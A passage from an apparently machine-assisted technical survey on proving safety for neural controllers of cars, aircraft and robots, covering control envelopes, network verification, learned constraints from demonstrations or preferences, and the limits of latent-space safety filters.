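In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a more realistic version for a car that follows another on a motorway. They used KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. They wrote a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state, and proved that any controller that obeys it avoids a collision on a trip of any length, even if the car in front can brake at full force at any moment.

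A neural network trained in a standard motorway simulator was then tested from 1,000 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. When the car in front made an emergency stop and the network's car had weaker brakes, the network crashed from 996 of those states. Sudden stops had been rare in its training. With either of two filters based on the envelope, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. One filter replaced any forbidden action with braking. The other, a shield, chose the action the network ranked highest among those the envelope permitted.

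A filter needs correct measurements of distance and speed, which it may have to get from learned features. It also needs a fallback that is always available. Braking can be the fallback for a car, but not for an aeroplane, which can't stop in mid-air.

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, uses the same kind of envelope to verify the network itself, so no filter has to run. In every state from which the envelope guarantees safety, the network must choose an action that the envelope permits. For the car, the verifier would search all states with enough room to stop for one in which the network coasts or accelerates without enough room to do so safely. This check examines only the network, but its result covers the car's behaviour for all time because the envelope's proof already accounts for how the car moves.

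Such requirements contain terms like $v^2$, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool that approximates these terms with straight lines and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

The method was applied to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, using an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. Each network had 270 ReLU neurons. The analysis covered encounters with an aircraft in level flight and left out the advice "clear of conflict". It considered eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice. In two cases, the networks' advice never led to a near-collision from any state that the envelope covers, and each proof took about 20 minutes. In the other six, the networks were unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 counterexample regions per case. In one example, a network's advice changed from climb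 to descend, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer an airship in the wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

Researchers found the same pattern in a lane-keeping task. They compared neural controllers with a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the car. The neural controllers matched the conventional one under normal conditions, but the researchers found counterexamples for three of them within minutes. They too had reduced safety over time to requirements on single decisions. Their analysis accounted for the controller's view of the road ahead, which avoided false alarms about bends that appear without warning.

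A network can pass every test run and still crash from many other starting states. For their second network, Prebet and colleagues made sudden stops common in training and cut the size to two layers of 16 neurons. The network then completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash, which by the $3/n$ rule puts its crash rate below about 0.3% for starting states drawn in the same way. VerSAILLE still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. When the researchers started the simulator from a representative state in each region, with the car in front braking hard, they recorded 8,713 crashes. This is consistent with the test result because random starting states rarely fell in those regions.

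### A policy built to be checkable

Developers can also design the policy to be easy to prove safe. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) surrounds the forbidden region with a buffer and forces the network to be affine inside the buffer, meaning its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. An affine function on a region with flat sides takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so the auditor only has to check those.

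The constraint has the form $Cs\le d$, where $s$ is the state and $C$ a list of weights. For a robot arm, it could be a limit on how far the hand may reach. The real motion is not exactly affine, so the method also needs a number $\varepsilon$ that limits how far it departs from an affine approximation inside the buffer. The policy must satisfy

$$C\dot s\le-2\varepsilon\quad\text{at every corner of the buffer.}$$

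The approximate motion at the corners is then at most $-\varepsilon$. Because both the policy and the approximation are affine, this bound also holds throughout the buffer. The true motion differs from the approximation by at most $\varepsilon$, so $C\dot s\le0$ everywhere in the buffer and the robot can't cross it. If the robot acts in discrete time steps, the buffer must also be too wide to cross in one step.

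The method doesn't need the equations of motion, but it needs an estimate of $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee holds only if that estimate is at least as large as the true value. A much larger estimate makes the policy harder to train, because the policy has to push away from the limit more strongly.

The method also requires a deterministic environment and a constraint that actions affect directly. A limit on the car's speed would qualify because braking changes the speed at once, but a limit on its distance to a wall would not, since braking affects that distance only through the speed. The published method therefore can't solve the braking example, although it could handle a robot whose actions set its speed directly.

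Bouvier and colleagues report that, on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, their policy beat all the methods they compared it with on both constraint satisfaction and reward, even though it was forced to be affine near the limit. This suggests that the restriction, which takes away some of the policy's freedom, can have little effect on reward when it applies only to a small region. But a test on one simulated arm can't show how the method would do on a crowded pavement, where the forbidden regions move and may surround the robot.

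*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) trains controllers together with flat-sided sets that the system provably never leaves, even under disturbances.

### The gap between the model and the world

Every proof about behaviour over time assumes a model of the environment, and the real environment can differ from that model. If rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 3 m/s², its stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 to 67 metres. A car that starts to brake 40 metres from the wall, the minimum distance its proof allows, will then hit the wall at about 13 m/s.

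The motorway study shows that a model can fail to match even a simulator. In the written specification, "brake" always slows the car, but in the simulator's original settings it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues had to change the settings before their proof applied.

Even then, the simulator produced crashes that the proof ruled out. In 40 runs behind a braking car and 181 in ordinary traffic, the network's car crashed even when the researchers made it brake as hard as it could. The simulator's time step caused these crashes. A simulator that updates ten times a second, and moves the car at the speed it had at the start of each step, gives a stopping distance of 41 metres when the exact distance is 40. Shorter steps eliminated these crashes, but almost all of the crashes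 caused by the network remained. The error here was in the simulator, but Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that a proof can also be wrong where a simulator is right.

Using a learned model makes the gap harder to see. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) calculates sets of states from which a car can always stay in its lane, but it models the car's motion with a neural network trained to imitate a simple steering equation. The guarantee holds for the network, and the paper leaves the mismatch between the network and other models to future work.

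One answer to the objection is to prove safety for a range of models. Prebet and colleagues' proof covers any reaction time up to a stated limit and any braking force within stated bounds. A proof for all braking forces of at least 3 m/s² would cover both the wet road and the dry one, but the car would have to stay 67 metres away when 40 would often be enough. This approach covers only the uncertainty that someone thought to include. Prebet and colleagues' proof is for a single lane, so it does not cover a car that cuts in from the side.

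A system can also check the model at runtime and fall back on a cautious mode when the world does something the model rules out. Prebet and colleagues tried this, but the simulator departed from the model so often that the full check would have switched their shield off in most situations, so they kept only the most safety-critical part of the check.

Simulated test runs also depend on a model, but whoever writes a proof has to state its assumptions, which gives an auditor something easier to measure than collisions. If a proof shows that the car can't hit the wall as long as its brakes achieve 3 m/s², the auditor can test the brakes. After 3,000 independent stops on the roads and in the weather named in the claim, all at 3 m/s² or better, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the brakes fall short in fewer than one stop in 1,000. The guarantee is then statistical again, but it rests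 on a braking test that the auditor can repeat thousands of times without endangering anyone.

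## Which guarantees survive when the constraint is learned

A rule like "don't crowd people on the pavement" is harder to write down than a limit on braking distance, so a developer may infer it from demonstrations or from people's judgements of recorded trips. An audit then has to support two claims, compliance and adequacy. Compliance means that the policy $\pi$ satisfies the learned constraint, and adequacy means that any policy that satisfies the learned constraint also satisfies the intended one. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of policies that meet the intended budgets and $\hat{\mathcal F}$ is the set that meet the learned ones, compliance is $\pi\in\hat{\mathcal F}$ and adequacy is $\hat{\mathcal F}\subseteq\mathcal F$. The two claims together imply $\pi\in\mathcal F$, but neither does alone.

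Test runs, network verifiers and barrier functions can still show that a policy obeys its constraint, because they work the same way whether an engineer or a learning algorithm chose the constraint. But none of them compares the learned constraint with the intended one, so the robot that learned to keep to the middle of the pavement could pass every check and still hit people on a narrow street.

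A learned constraint can be adequate even if it is far too strict. For example, a rule that forbids all movement is adequate, so researchers also measure how much a learned constraint reduces the policy's return.

### When one cost model both trains and grades a policy

An early method for learning a constraint as a neural network comes from Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their illustration, an agent can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion is standing on it, and the simulator contains no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. Given the expert's trips and the reward, the method repeats two steps:

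1. It trains a policy to maximise the reward under the current constraint.
2. It adjusts the constraint network to allow what the expert did and to forbid what only the policy did.

At first the policy takes the lower bridge. The network then learns to forbid that bridge, and the policy switches to the upper one.

By the end of training, the policy has been trained against the same network that defines the constraint. If an auditor grades the policy with that network, a low cost only confirms that training worked. The network could still miss a second lion on a road that no quick route uses, because the expert's trips contain no evidence about it.

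Training also tends to find a cost model's mistakes. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 routes that all have a true cost of 0.2, twice the budget of 0.1. The learned model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each estimate has only a 2.3% chance of falling within the budget, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 does, and training searches for such a route. If the same model is then used to check the resulting policy, the policy passes every time. A second model with independent errors would reject the route 98% of the time, but a model trained on the same recordings is likely to share the first one's errors.

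This happened with constraints learned from preferences in experiments by Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. In this approach, people compare pairs of trips and also label each trip safe or unsafe. The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two learned costs into a probability:

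$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C(\tau_1)-\hat C(\tau_2)}} .$$

Training adjusts $\hat C$ until these probabilities match people's choices, with safe trips scoring below zero and unsafe ones above. The policy must then keep its average $\hat C$ at or below zero.

A model can get every comparison and every label right and still pass a policy that exceeds a limit on average cost. Suppose nine trips out of ten have a true cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 100, with a limit of 5 on the average. The true average is 10, twice the limit. A model that scores the harmless trips −1 and the harmful one +1 ranks and labels every trip correctly, but its average score is −0.8, so the policy passes.

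Li and colleagues trained simulated robots on learned constraints and then measured a true cost that the learned constraints were supposed to capture. These are the average true costs on three navigation tasks, over five training runs each:

| Task | Limit | Policy trained on the true cost | Policy trained on the standard preference model | Policy trained on Li and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
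| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

According to the paper, all these policies satisfied the constraints they were trained on. But the policies trained with the standard preference model exceeded the true cost limit here and on two of three further tasks. On Goal, that model's policy also had the highest return of all the methods. An auditor with only the learned cost model would have approved it.

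The improved cost model is trained to score unsafe trips above a positive level $\delta$ instead of just above zero, which raises the average. In the example with ten trips, a score of 10 for the harmful trip would bring the average to 0.1, and the policy would fail. Too large a $\delta$ makes the policy overcautious, so Li and colleagues collect new labels on the policy's trips during training and adjust $\delta$ until the model predicts the same share of unsafe trips as the labels show. Without these new labels, the true cost on Goal was 22.70, above the limit. The labels don't come from the cost model, so they keep the check from being circular. The method assumes that people label every trip correctly.

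### What safe demonstrations can certify

One method, CoCoRL, has a proof of adequacy. Lindner and colleagues designed it for recordings of people who had different goals but obeyed the same rules, such as drivers turning left and drivers turning right. It doesn't require their rewards or a model of the environment.

CoCoRL describes each demonstrated policy by its feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature over a trip:

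$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\mathbb E_{P,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Each cost is a weighted sum of features, so $J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi)$. The weights $\phi_j$, the budgets $\xi_j$ and the number of constraints are all unknown.

Suppose two policies are safe, and the robot flips a weighted coin before each trip to decide which to follow. The expected cost of this mixture is $\lambda J_j(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_j(\pi_2)$, which is at most $\xi_j$ because both costs are. The safe policies therefore form a convex set, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between two of its members. CoCoRL takes the smallest convex set that contains all the demonstrations, their convex hull. A policy $\pi$ belongs to this set, $\mathcal S$, if its feature expectations are a mixture of the demonstrated ones,

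$$\mathbf f(\pi)=w_1\,\mathbf f(\pi_1)+\dots+w_k\,\mathbf f(\pi_k),$$

where none of the proportions $w_i$ is negative and together they add up to 1.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that every policy in $\mathcal S$ is safe. The proof takes one line:

$$J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi_i)\le\sum_i w_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j .$$

This holds for any weights and budgets that the demonstrators obeyed, so CoCoRL doesn't have to infer them. The demonstrators must be safe, but they don't have to be good at the task.

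Suppose a delivery robot's policies are described by two features, the share of a trip spent within a metre of someone and the share spent above walking pace. (Discounting doesn't change the argument.) Operators demonstrate three policies, at (0.2, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1). CoCoRL certifies a new policy at (0.4, 0.4) because it lies halfway between the first two. It doesn't certify a policy at (0.5, 0.5), where the shares add up to 1, because they add up to at most 0.8 in every demonstration and therefore in every mixture of demonstrations.

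The hull is a triangle, and its three sides are the learned constraints:

$$x_1+x_2\le0.8,\qquad x_2\le5x_1-0.4,\qquad x_1\le5x_2-0.4 .$$

Any standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy for a new task within these limits. The limits exclude (0, 0), the point for a robot that always drives slowly and keeps away from people, because CoCoRL isn't given any information about which features are harmful. An auditor who knows that more closeness or more speed never lowers the cost can add to the certified set every policy whose totals for both features are no higher than those of a policy already in it.

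No method could certify (0.5, 0.5) from these demonstrations alone. The intended rule could be that the two shares add up to at most 0.8, which (0.5, 0.5) breaks, or that neither share exceeds 0.6, which it obeys. All three demonstrations obey both rules. Corollary 1 generalises this to any policy outside the hull. The sides of the hull form a set of constraints that every demonstration obeys and such a policy breaks, so $\mathcal S$ is the largest set that the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe.

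If we also assume that each operator was maximising a reward that is some weighted sum of the features, we can prove some policies unsafe. Any such reward that made (0.2, 0.6) the best of the three demonstrations would rate (0.2, 0.9) even higher, so the operator would have chosen (0.2, 0.9) if the rules had allowed it. Whether (0.5, 0.5) is safe remains undecided even under this assumption.

Real recordings give only estimates of the feature expectations. If the estimated cost of every demonstration is at most $\varepsilon$ too low, every policy in the estimated hull exceeds its budgets by at most $\varepsilon$. For this to hold with probability $1-\delta$, given $d$ features, $n$ constraints and $k$ demonstrated policies, the paper asks for more than

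$$\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

recorded trips per policy. The printed proof seems to leave out the squares in McDiarmid's inequality, the result it relies on. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a trip's discounted cost lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n_{\text{traj}}\ \ge\ \frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With four features, four constraints, 200 demonstrated policies, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the printed bound is about 19,400 trips per policy and the corrected one about 48,400. Accepting an error of 1, a tenth of the largest possible cost, reduces the corrected figure to 484, which is still a lot of trips for one human operator. Lindner and colleagues say that when several trips by the same policy aren't available, a guarantee may need further assumptions, such as that every recorded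 trip was safe by itself.

### A harmful feature that nobody recorded

The certificate for (0.4, 0.4) becomes false if harm depends on something outside the two recorded features. Suppose people get hurt when the robot drives above walking pace close to them, and the intended rule allows this for at most 5% of a trip. The operators never did this, because they always slowed down near people. The new policy spends 40% of its trip close to people and drives above walking pace during exactly that 40%. Its recorded features are (0.4, 0.4), so CoCoRL certifies it, although it exceeds the intended limit eightfold.

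If someone had recorded "fast and close" as a third feature, its value would have been 0 in all three demonstrations. It would also have been 0 in every mixture of them, so the new policy, at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), would have been outside the hull. Theorem 1 is still correct, but its assumption that the cost is a weighted sum of the recorded features fails here, and no amount of data on the two original features can reveal the failure. Lindner and colleagues name the need for safe demonstrations and for suitable features as the method's main limitations.

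Their experiments did not test this failure. The first set used 100 random ten-by-ten grids, each with 20 goals, 10 cells that the agent could visit only rarely, and four constraints. The features counted how often the agent took each action in each cell, so none could be missing. CoCoRL always found safe policies, and with more demonstrations it approached the best safe return. None of the methods that inferred a reward or penalty from the demonstrations learned to be safe, not even one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. Reusing the best demonstrated policy worked as well as CoCoRL, including when the goals moved. But when the researchers changed how the environment responded to actions, by removing random moves that had occurred 20% of the time, the reused policy became unsafe, while CoCoRL stayed safe.

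The second set used a simulated road junction. The hidden constraints limited speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road, and CoCoRL received exactly these four features. In one test, it learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. Every policy it found inside the hull met the true constraints. When it found no such policy, the car stopped before the junction and received no reward, but with about 200 demonstrations the returns were high. Cars trained on an inferred reward mostly avoided crashes, but they broke the speed limit and followed too closely. The hidden constraints allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps, so these experiments test whether CoCoRL recovers a constraint, not whether the car drives safely.

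### States where failure has happened and states where it is inevitable

CoCoRL limits totals over a trip, but many methods, known as inverse constraint learning, instead learn which individual states to forbid. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025), these methods usually recover the set of states from which the demonstrator could no longer have avoided failure. That set is larger than the failure set, for example the places where the trees are, which researchers generally assumed the methods recover.

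The argument starts with a lemma about an expert who maximises some objective and never fails. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the backward reachable tube, because entering the tube leads to failure. The converse holds because the tube contains the failure set. The two rules therefore have the same best policies, and safe demonstrations can't show which rule the expert had in mind. For example, if a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, a skilled driver will never be recorded at that speed with less than 40 metres to the wall, whether the driver's rule is "don't hit the wall" or "always leave room to stop".

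A theorem then identifies what an ideal learner would recover. The learner first trains a policy with no constraint, adding a bonus for randomness that makes the policy visit every state. It then trains a classifier to tell this policy's states from the expert's. If $\rho(s)$ measures how often a policy visits state $s$, the best possible classifier gives the score

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

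which is infinite wherever the expert never goes. Under the theorem's assumptions, those states are exactly the tube.

The theorem assumes a known reward, perfect optimisation, a constraint that can be any function of the state, and an expert random enough to visit every state outside the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is hard to guarantee in practice, though demonstrations of many different tasks help. If that assumption fails, the learner also forbids states that the expert had no reason to visit, so the theorem describes the best case.

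Qadri and colleagues tested the theory by simulating a Dubins car, a simple vehicle described by its position and heading, near a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and turn by up to 1.5 units, and a sluggish one by only 0.7. They collected about 200 demonstrations with various starting points and goals, ran an existing learning algorithm, and compared the learned region with each vehicle's true tube, which they computed on a grid of 8 million cells. The learned region resembled the tube in both cases, and it was larger for the sluggish car although the obstacle was the same. The agile car's tube was almost identical to the obstacle. The researchers suggest that earlier work gave the wrong impression because it often used agile systems. Their evidence comes from one obstacle and three training runs, and they attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations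 didn't cover.

This matters when a constraint moves from one machine to another. Suppose the demonstrations come from a car that can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the learned constraint forbids being any closer to the wall at that speed. A developer then installs the constraint in a car that can brake at only 5 m/s², which needs 40 metres. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, the constraint classifies the state as safe, but this car can no longer avoid the wall. Even if it brakes fully from there, a monitor that checks states one at a time will raise no alarm until the car is 17 metres from the wall and still travelling at 16 m/s.

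A planner could use the same constraint safely if it predicted the whole trip with the car's real brakes. It would have to start braking 40 metres from the wall, because braking any later would take the car into the forbidden region. In the ideal case, the learned region contains the failure set, so a car that never enters the region never crashes, whatever its brakes. But the constraint may be too strict. A car with the stronger brakes would keep 40 metres away if its constraint was learned from a car with the weaker ones, and on some tasks a constraint learned from a less agile machine may be impossible to satisfy.

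CoCoRL's constraints transfer because they apply to whole trips and to features, such as collisions, whose meaning doesn't depend on the machine. When the dynamics change, the training algorithm recalculates the policy's totals, and the proof of Theorem 1 still applies because it never uses the transition probabilities. By contrast, a learned label for a single state depends on the demonstrator's brakes, because it marks where that driver could no longer have stopped.

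Qadri and colleagues suggest that state constraints might also transfer better if researchers learned them from features that don't depend on the dynamics. Another proposal is to collect demonstrations from several different machines and forbid only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. The set of forbidden states would be closer to the failure set if the machines were more agile.

### Learning a constraint without examples of harm

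Recordings of careful operators contain no collisions, and causing collisions to record them would do the harm the constraint is meant to prevent. Two methods from 2026 instead generate examples of collisions in a learned simulator.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, assume that the demonstrators did as well as the rules allowed. Their method has four steps:

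1. It learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations.
2. It makes random changes to the demonstrated actions and predicts where they would lead.
3. It keeps the variations with a higher predicted return than the original, including an estimate of the return still to come.
4. It trains a constraint network to mark these variations as unsafe and the demonstrations as safe.

If a demonstrated trip earns the highest return the rules allow, any trip with a higher return must break the rules. This argument requires a perfect demonstrator, the true dynamics and exact estimates of future return. Zhang and colleagues don't expect to have these in practice. For example, a demonstrator who always waits an unnecessary second at the kerb would make quicker, harmless trips look forbidden.

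The researchers measured how much the learned unsafe regions overlapped with the hidden true ones in four mazes, dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. The average overlap was 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe policies. If two regions of equal size overlap by 0.707, about 17% of each lies outside the other. When a planner used the learned maps, the vehicle spent 4% to 9% of its time in truly forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of these violations came from cutting corners, which caused violations of up to 6% even with the true map.

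On five simulated walking and running robots, Zhang and colleagues' method reduced true violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE. One hopping robot still broke the hidden constraint in about 18 of every 1,000 steps, and none of the learned constraints was adequate in the strict sense.

In a simpler test, the form of the constraint was known and only one number was missing. Two robots had to keep their position from going below −3. The method estimated limits of −2.98 and −2.05, both stricter than the true one. For the robot with the larger error, ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which would let it go almost a full unit too far.

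The missing knowledge can also come from a written description of the rule. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, give a language model a description of the task and its safety rule, and ask it for a cost function somewhat stricter than the rule. They accept the function if it flags every example in a set of up to 100 known unsafe ones, as well as a reasonable share of the safe data. Otherwise they send the results back to the language model for another attempt, and if no attempt succeeds, they use the best one.

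The PROCO method then uses a learned dynamics model to look for states that are still safe but lead to failure within a few steps. Such states are common in robot data because a person often stops the recording just before a collision. Without this step, a learning algorithm would treat the last moment before a collision as a good example.

Xue and colleagues measured the true cost of the resulting policies on 17 simulated tasks. FISOR, an existing algorithm for learning safe policies from recorded data, was safe on none of them when trained only on safe data. Combined with PROCO, it was safe on 15. The average true cost fell from 10.7 times the limit to 0.6 times, while the average return, on a scale set by the recorded data, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The method aims for no violations, but policies counted as safe up to an average cost of 10 per episode.

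The 100 unsafe examples are much weaker evidence. If a cost function flags all of 100 new, independent unsafe examples, an auditor can put its miss rate below about 3%. But these examples guided the revisions, so they don't support even that conclusion. People can at least read a written cost function and object to what it leaves out.

### Finding out where the demonstrations fall short

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level and is designed to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. For each trip, a network estimates how strongly the demonstrations count for and against it. The method turns these estimates into a probability distribution for how acceptable the trip is, then uses a low value from that distribution instead of the average. At 90% confidence,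 this value is 0.46 with two demonstrations in favour and none against, and 0.90 with 20 in favour and none against.

A few demonstrations therefore produce a strict constraint, and adding more loosens it. If the best policy under the constraint earns less reward than the user needs, the method reports that it needs more demonstrations. But the 90% comes from a distribution the network fitted to the demonstrations, and if the fit is poor, the constraint can still be too loose.

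The choice of demonstrations matters as well as their number. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty at each point. Their algorithm finds where the constraint's boundary is most uncertain, then requests a demonstration whose start and goal would make an efficient route reach the boundary there. In simulations and on a real robot arm with seven joints, this recovered the constraint more accurately than random requests did. An auditor of the delivery robot could likewise ask an operator to demonstrate a policy near (0.5, 0.5). If the operator can do so within the rules, the hull grows to include it.

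The simulator in these experiments provided a true cost. A robot on the street has no such reference, but an auditor can ask people to judge trips that the finished policy has made. If they find no violation in 3,000 trips drawn at random, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever costs the learned model assigns to those trips. Any violations they find show where the learned cost is too low. However, the judges need to see enough to recognise harm, and video from the robot's cameras would not have shown the passengers falling inside the bus in Tallinn.

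## Which guarantees survive when the features are learned

CoCoRL's certificate became false when nobody had recorded the feature that made the robot dangerous. An encoder can cause the same failure even when the camera records that feature, because it may omit the feature from the latent, the encoder's compressed version of the image. A constraint, barrier function or safety filter computed from the latent then cannot take the feature into account.

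Engineers accept this risk because some rules are hard to express any other way. "Don't spill the contents of the bag" can't be written as a simple formula using a robot arm's joint angles, but a network can learn to recognise a spill in a picture.

### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for rules of this kind. It has three learned parts:

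1. A world model, which consists of an encoder that turns images into a latent $z$ and a network that predicts the next latent from the current one and an action.
2. A failure classifier $\ell(z)$, which is positive for situations that people labelled safe and negative for failures.
3. A value function $V(z)$, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on.

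With $z'$ as the predicted next latent after action $a$, the value function should satisfy

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

States with a negative $V$ form the backward reachable tube, as far as the world model can represent it. Before each action, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow. If $V$ is too low at the predicted latent state, the filter substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

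In a simulation of a car near an obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues could calculate which states allowed the car to avoid a crash. They started the car in 250 of these states and let the filter drive using images and the car's heading. It avoided a crash in 240 cases, compared with 246 for a filter that received the true state. On a real robot arm that lifted an open bag of sweets, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% when the arm's policy had learned from careless demonstrations. But Nakamura and colleagues warn that even a perfectly computed filter is designed to prevent failure only in the robot's "representation of the world".

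### States that share a latent

The fiber of a latent is the set of all physical states that the encoder maps to it. If a red signal beside a bright advertisement is in the same fiber as a green signal, a filter that uses only the latent can't distinguish them. A filter that never lets the delivery robot enter the street on red must then also stop it on green, so the robot can't deliver to customers on the other side.

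To avoid wrong verdicts, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, count a latent as safe only if every state that the encoder maps to it is safe. They prove that a barrier function on the latent then keeps the real system safe, provided the function leaves a margin proportional to the world model's error. But a single unsafe state is enough to disqualify a latent, so there may be no safe latents left.

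### A failure that no monitor of the latent can detect

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a system in which exactly this happens. Its state consists of two numbers, and the encoder keeps only the first, so $z=x_1$. With a simple choice of constants, the system is

$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2,\qquad h=1-x_1-x_2 .$$

The action $u$ moves $x_1$, while the hidden number $x_2$ grows in proportion to its own size. The function $h$ measures true safety, and a state is safe as long as $h\ge0$. Suppose $x_1$ starts at 0 and the policy always chooses $u=0$, so the latent never changes. If $x_2$ starts at 0, it stays there and $h$ is always 1. If it starts at 0.01, then

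$$x_2(t)=0.01\,e^{t},\qquad h(t)=1-0.01\,e^{t},$$

and $h$ reaches zero when $e^t=100$, after about 4.6 seconds.

| Time | Latent barrier, $1-z$ | World model's error | True safety if $x_2$ starts at 0 | True safety if $x_2$ starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.48 |
| 6 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3.03 |

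The world model in this example predicts without error that $z$ changes at the rate $u$, and the barrier $1-z$ passes every check on the latent. Any program that receives only the latents and actions gets the same inputs in the safe run and the unsafe one, so it must give the same output for both. The same is true of any alarm based on the world model's prediction errors.

Replacing the barrier doesn't help either. Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function of the latent that never exceeds the true safety of any reachable state. Such a function must have a finite value at $z=0$, but the true safety of reachable states with $z=0$ eventually falls below any finite value, so no certificate exists.

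The hidden direction has three properties, and removing any one of them opens a way out:

- **The latent never reveals it.** If $x_2$ also influenced $x_1$, so that $\dot x_1=u+c\,x_2$, a monitor could calculate $x_2=(\dot z-u)/c$. With $c=0.01$ this would multiply any measurement error by 100, but the failure would no longer be undetectable in principle.
- **It is unstable.** If $x_2$ shrank at the same rate instead of growing, it would never exceed its starting value of 0.01, and a margin of 0.01 would cover it.
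- **The harm has no limit.** If $h$ were $1-x_1-\tanh(x_2)$, the hidden number could never subtract more than 1. The function $-z$ would then be a valid certificate, although a very cautious one.

The third property alone rules out a certificate. The other two explain how unlimited harm can develop from a small, bounded start without showing in the latent.

Ordinary training can produce an encoder like this. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders that learn by predicting the next latent, with a penalty that keeps the latents from all becoming the same. It proves that, for some linear systems, an encoder can minimize this training objective while discarding every unstable direction. The remaining stable directions can be perfectly predictable by themselves, so the objective doesn't reward keeping the unstable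 ones.

They also trained such world models on images of a cart that balances a pole. A standard feedback controller designed from the latent failed in all ten trials. But two planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with the same models, so the encoders had kept at least some of the information.

### How much safety carries over

If the hidden harm is limited, a guarantee about the latent still says something about the real system. Mootz and colleagues' transfer theorem uses four quantities:

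- $\alpha$ is the rate in the barrier condition. On the world model, the latent barrier $\phi(z)$ may fall no faster than $\alpha\,\phi(z)$.
- $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$, which limits how much the barrier can change for a given change in the latent.
- $\gamma$ is the latent-model error, the largest difference between how fast the latent really changes and how fast the world model predicts it will change.
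- $D$ is the fiber defect. For each latent $z$, the auditor picks one reference state $x_z$ on its fiber. $D$ is the largest amount by which any reachable state is less safe than the reference state that shares its latent:

$$D=\sup_{z}\ \sup_{x\,\in\,\text{fiber of }z}\big[h(x_z)-h(x)\big].$$

The barrier must also not overstate the safety of the reference states, so $\phi(z)\le h(x_z)$. If the system starts with $\phi\ge-L\gamma/\alpha$, its true safety then always satisfies

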